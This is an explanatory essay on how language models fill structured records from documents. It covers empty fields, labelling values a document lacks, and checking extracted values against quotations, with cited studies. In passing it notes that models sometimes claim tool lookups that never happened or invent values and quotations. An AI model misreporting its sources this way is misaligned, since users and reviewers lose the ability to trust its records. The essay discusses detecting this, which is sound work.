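These models date from early 2025, and no AbsenceBench scores for current models seem to be available. The task also differs from extraction, where the form lists the fields to look for. If the explanation is right, it should be easier for models to leave a date empty when a page has a "Published:" label with nothing after it than when it has no date line at all. Nobody seems to have tested this, and models' trouble with blank fields on dense forms suggests that a label isn't always enough.

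The same weakness can affect scoring when a language model is the judge. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an invented medical consultation in which the researchers deleted an important examination finding from the doctor's notes. A model that judged the notes as a whole approved them. A procedure that checked one fact at a time found the omission, but missed it when the notes' conclusion still mentioned the finding. A judge that reads a whole extracted record at once could also miss a field that the extracting model should have filled in. Comparing the record with a reference answer field by field avoids this problem.

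### Reporting the outcomes separately

An evaluator can avoid choosing between support and truth by recording two things for each field: the true value, and whether the input supports it. The creators of MOLE recorded something similar when they marked which values each research paper contained. With both pieces of information, the evaluator can report five counts:

- true values that the input supports
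- true values that it doesn't support
- false values
- fields that the model was right to leave empty
- fields that it should have filled in

SentinelOne's two error rates for empty fields are less detailed than these counts.

People with different purposes can then weight the same counts differently. An analyst might give a correctly recalled "Brinelatch" a full point, while someone compiling a history of Northmoor's publications might deduct a point for it.

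## What should a model do when it can supply a value that the document lacks?

Suppose a model is filling in Northmoor's record and can supply "Brinelatch", either from a threat database or from memory. The extraction system's developer can have the model leave the field empty, fill it and label where the value came from, put the value in a separate field for added information, or ask the user.

Leaving the field empty suits anyone who needs to know what the document contains, and a reviewer can check the empty field using only the document. But it discards a value that somebody may have to look up later, and it doesn't show whether the document lacked the value or the model overlooked it.

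A labelled value avoids that loss, as long as the label stays with it. If an analyst copies the malware family column into a spreadsheet without the label column, nobody using the spreadsheet can tell recalled names from stated ones. Putting recalled names in a separate field guards against this. The record would have an empty "family in document" field and a "family added" field containing Brinelatch, so an analyst who copies only the first column gets only what the documents support. However, the record is larger, and searches have to cover both columns.

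Adding values that a document lacks can be useful. *Paper2Data* (You, Piao and colleagues, 2026) presents a catalogue of the urban datasets described in about 15,700 scientific articles. Many of the links in the articles no longer worked, so a separate program searched the web for replacements. On a test set of 307 datasets, the number with a correct, working link rose from 110 to 221. A second field for the new links would be useful here, because a catalogue that kept only the new links would hide which ones the articles had given.

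Asking the user works when someone is available to answer and there are few documents. It is impractical when the system processes ten thousand reports overnight, unless it asks one question about the whole batch beforehand, such as whether to take missing titles from web addresses.

### An audit, a search index and an urgent investigation

An auditor checking what Northmoor told its customers needs the field left empty, because even a correct "Brinelatch" would be an error in that record. The record can include the title from the address if it labels the title as inferred, since the auditor may need the exact wording.

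The added field is more useful in a search index. Somebody who searches for "Brinelatch" would want to find Northmoor's report even though the page never names the family. The index can search both fields and display only the document's own values. If the added name is wrong, the searcher usually gets one irrelevant result.

During an attack, an analyst may want any lead within minutes, including the name of a malware family that the model only remembers. The system should show the name immediately, with its label, without delaying the record to ask a question. A wrong name could send a team looking for the wrong traces for hours, so the analyst needs to see whether it came from a database or has no source. Software that blocks traffic automatically should ignore names without a source.

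### How instructions and formats push the model

Many AI services can force a model's output to fit a format the developer specifies. If the format requires a publication date and doesn't permit null, the model has to produce a date even if the document doesn't give one. The forced choice of a licence in MOLE had the same effect. The remedy is to permit null in every field whose value a document might lack. A phrase like "Not stated" also works in a text field, but a field that accepts only dates will reject it.

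People also fill in forms from what they know. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked at 139 papers whose authors had ticked boxes for the climate models and experiments involved. Only 51% of the ticked items appeared anywhere in the papers' text. A form that doesn't say whether to use outside knowledge therefore encourages both experts and models to add information that the document lacks.

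A fixed format can also exclude information that the document supports. Acharya and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract 39,964 statements from 2,000 climate papers, each linking two things by a relation from a fixed list. A program removed 11,050 statements that didn't fit the permitted combinations. A second model judged 93.4% of the removed statements correct. For example, one paper stated that a certain climate model produces a wind variable, but the format allowed only a component of a model to produce variables.

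The aCTIon system, which extracts data from threat reports, was an early attempt to control outside knowledge by instruction. Siracusano, Sanvito and colleagues (2023), in *Time for aCTIon*, worried that GPT-3.5 would make up malware names, so they told it to use only information in the input. Taken literally, this rule also excludes sound inferences. A model can't infer "phishing" from a fake invoice without knowing what phishing is, or a headline from a slug without knowing how websites make slugs. Siracusano and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by defining each kind of information in the prompt, even if the model had probably learned the definition already. A developer can do the same for Northmoor by adding a line explaining that the last part of an address usually contains the headline. This makes the knowledge part of the input and lets the developer choose what to allow.

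Siracusano and colleagues acknowledged that instructions guarantee nothing, and added a second step in which GPT-3.5 had to confirm that each value was in the original report. In their tests this check found no errors, which could mean that the first step made none or that the check missed them. They sensibly kept human analysts in the review.

The wording of a question also matters. One of aCTIon's example prompts asks who the target of the attack is, which assumes that the report identifies one. A similar question about the attacker would be riskier, because only 54% of the records that aCTIon's analysts produced by hand from 204 reports named an attacking group. The right answer would have been blank nearly half the time.

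### "Do not guess" was not enough

In *AtlasNLP*, Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026) used a much stricter prompt. They were cataloguing language datasets by the country whose people or content each represents, and research papers often don't state that country. They told GPT-4o mini not to guess, to write "Not stated" for anything the paper didn't support, and to back every other field with a page number and a quotation of at most 20 words.

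People then audited 400 of the resulting records and found the wrong country in 187. The model had assigned one dataset to the United States because its creators worked at the University of Pittsburgh, although the paper described the participants only as native English speakers. Here the model answered a slightly different question from the one Nwatu and colleagues meant to ask, but it invented nothing, and a quotation giving the university would be genuine.

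They tightened the definition of a represented country and reprocessed every paper with a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini. The model first collected evidence for each country. In a separate step, without access to the original answers, it classified each proposed country as explicit, inferred or unsupported. A dataset in Egyptian Arabic could support Egypt as an inference, while one in Arabic supported no country.

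The new procedure removed 177 of the 187 wrong assignments from the explicit category. The reviewers in the audit had found no supported country for 98 eligible records, and the procedure left 97 of these blank. These figures probably overstate its performance a little, because the same audit had shaped the new rules.

The caution reduced coverage. Of the 181 datasets with an explicit country in a human-made reference collection, the system gave an explicit country for only 87 (48%). Some of that gap may exist because the people could consult a dataset's web page, while the model had only the paper. When Nwatu and colleagues counted inferred countries on both sides, coverage rose to 61% (138 of 225), while the share of assigned countries that matched the reference barely changed, from 94.7% to 94.0%. A rule that allowed only "stated" or "blank" would have lost those extra answers, and a permissive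 rule would have mixed them with the stated ones.

### Checking each value against a quotation

A quotation is useful only if something checks it. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The model returns a quotation with each value, and preferably its location.
2. A program searches the saved input for the quotation. If it finds no exact match, it looks for the most similar passage and accepts it above a set threshold.
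3. A second model, or the same one with a new prompt, receives the value and the quotation and decides whether the quotation supports the value.
4. The system removes values that fail, or sends them to a person.

Approximate matching is necessary because a model may change a dash or a line break, and a program that converts PDFs to text introduces errors of its own. Acharya and colleagues measured how the threshold affects the result, using a similarity score from 0 to 100:

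| Minimum similarity | Quotations not found | Not found, leaving out tables and figures |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 7.7% | 1.4% |
| 75 | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| 70 | 6.1% | 0.6% |

Much of the mismatch came from tables and figures. Gemini read the PDFs directly, but the matching program searched text extracted by other software, which rendered tables differently. A failed match is therefore weak evidence that a model invented a quotation, unless the program searches exactly what the model received.

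A successful match can also mislead. If a model quoted Northmoor's sentence as "The first emails arrived on 8 March", with an 8 in place of the 3, only one of its 35 characters would be wrong. A common measure of similarity would score it at 97, far above any of these thresholds. Approximate matching penalizes short changes least, and extracted values are often short. A safer rule is to allow small differences in the surrounding words but require names, numbers and dates to match exactly, apart from known variations in format.

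Acharya and colleagues had a particular reason to worry about this, because they prompted the model to replace words such as "it" in its quotations with the full name of the thing meant. This makes a quotation easier to judge on its own, but the model has to interpret what the word refers to, and a long paragraph with the wrong name would still match.

Gemini 2.5 Flash performed the third step. It rejected 4,573 of the 27,900 statements that reached it, and the share judged correct rose from 94.7% to 99.0%. The same model did the judging, so part of the gain may be agreement with itself. Scidonia's second pass had the same problem, but the evidence here is better because three people also judged a sample. The majority accepted 625 of the 631 statements in it that the full procedure had kept. The step cost about $3, compared with about $400 for the extraction.

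The search for quotations is meant to catch invented ones, which the same measure can't detect because the judge saw only the statement and its quotation, never the paper. If a model had invented both, and they agreed with each other, the judge would have counted the statement as correct. The final score was 99.0% with or without the search, but without it, 845 more statements would have entered the database with quotations that nobody could trace to a paper.

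### What the check misses and what it wrongly rejects

A genuine quotation may not support the value beside it. You et al. require a verbatim excerpt for each field, find it by exact and then approximate matching, and compare its meaning with the value. They publish neither their threshold nor the share of values that failed. Their example record describes a set of walkability scores for American cities and includes a time period, a region and a link. Its only quotation explains that the scores run from 1 to 100. That sentence supports part of the summary but not the period from March 2013 to February 2016. A search would find the sentence and pass the record, so the comparison of meaning has to be made separately for every field.

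You et al. compared their fields with human annotations of 54 articles. Under the more lenient of two ways of pairing the datasets, 71.8% of the time periods agreed before a clean-up step and 90.8% after it. The clean-up standardized dates and rechecked values against the article, so the improvement doesn't measure what the quotations contributed.

A checking model can wrongly accept a recalled value when it has learned the same fact in training. A model that learned about Brinelatch in training might quote Northmoor's sentence about having covered an older version of the loader, and a checker that learned from the news coverage might accept the quotation as support. Acharya and colleagues allowed their checker to use knowledge of climate science to resolve abbreviations and implied names. Some allowance like this is unavoidable in a technical field. A useful limit is to accept a value only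 if a specialist who had never heard of the attack could get it from the quotation.

The check also rejects good values. When people judged a sample of the statements, the majority accepted 79% of those the checking model had rejected. In one case, the quotation described an upgrade of the land component to CLM4.0 but did not name the climate model it belonged to, which a reader of the whole paper would know. The format should allow several quotations when the evidence is spread over several pages.

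The title of Northmoor's report would fail at the second step if the program searched only the page's text. The program should also search the page's address and markup, and the model should be allowed to quote them. The title could still fail at the third step if the checker accepts only explicit statements. That is a reason to include "inferred" as a possible verdict, as Nwatu and colleagues did. It is usually better to move a rejected value to the field for added information, marked as unconfirmed, than to delete it.

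### A record that shows its sources

With these precautions, Northmoor's record could look like this, assuming that the system looked up the hash on 27 March 2025:

| Field | Value | Route | Evidence | Time of lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | The full SHA-256 string | Stated | The same string in the text | None |
| First emails | 3 March | Stated | "The first emails arrived on 3 March" | None |
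| Attack method | Phishing | Inferred | "emails with a fake invoice attached" | None |
| Title | New Loader Targets Baltic Port Operators | Inferred | The slug | None |
| Published | 2025-03 | Inferred | `2025/03` in the address | None |
| Family in document | Empty | Not stated | None | None |
| Family added | Brinelatch | Lookup | The database's saved response to the full hash | 27 March 2025, 14:05 UTC |

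The publication date includes only the month because the evidence doesn't give a day. The lookup includes a time because a database's answer can change. An analyst counting the companies that identified Brinelatch can ignore the last row and will correctly leave Northmoor out.

Ordinary software should fill in the route wherever it can, since models sometimes claim lookups that never happened. A program can check stated values and lookups against the saved input and the tool log, but it can't confirm that a model recalled a value. If the model had supplied "Brinelatch" without a lookup, the accurate label would be "no source found", perhaps with a note that the model described it as recalled. The system should also save the exact input, because a quotation is hard to verify once the page it came from has changed.

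### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how it wants its models to behave. The current version, dated 29 October 2026, rests on five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. By that standard, a model shouldn't report a database query it never made or present a guessed day as a known one.

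The Spec also applies to unstated assumptions. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new version discusses following both the letter and the spirit of an instruction at greater length than its predecessor. When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible meanings if it can, and seek clarification as needed. "Extract the malware family" could mean extracting only a family the document names, or also supplying one it lacks. A record with separate fields for the document's value and an added value covers both meanings.

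It is less clear how firmly such standards hold when the output format is strict. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version ranked the rule against lying above the advice to express uncertainty and state assumptions. That advice was a guideline, a weak default that context can implicitly override. An instruction to return only a date might well count as such context. In any case, a developer shouldn't rely on the document alone, because OpenAI's own tests, which predate the October revision, put the later GPT-5 models' overall compliance with the Spec in the mid-to-high 80s.

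Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, is the company's final authority on how it wants Claude to behave. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Emphasising character leaves more to the model's judgement in a case as narrow as an empty field. Anthropic wrote the document for its general-access models and says some specialised models don't fully fit it. It also warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document's ideals.

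A model can honestly leave a field empty or fill it with a value labelled as coming from outside the document. The choice belongs to the developer, whom OpenAI's Spec allows to direct an application within the company's limits. Whether an unlabelled value is honest depends on the name of the field. If the report doesn't name the malware and the model supplies "Brinelatch" from memory, the entry is true under "malware family" but false under "malware family named in the report".
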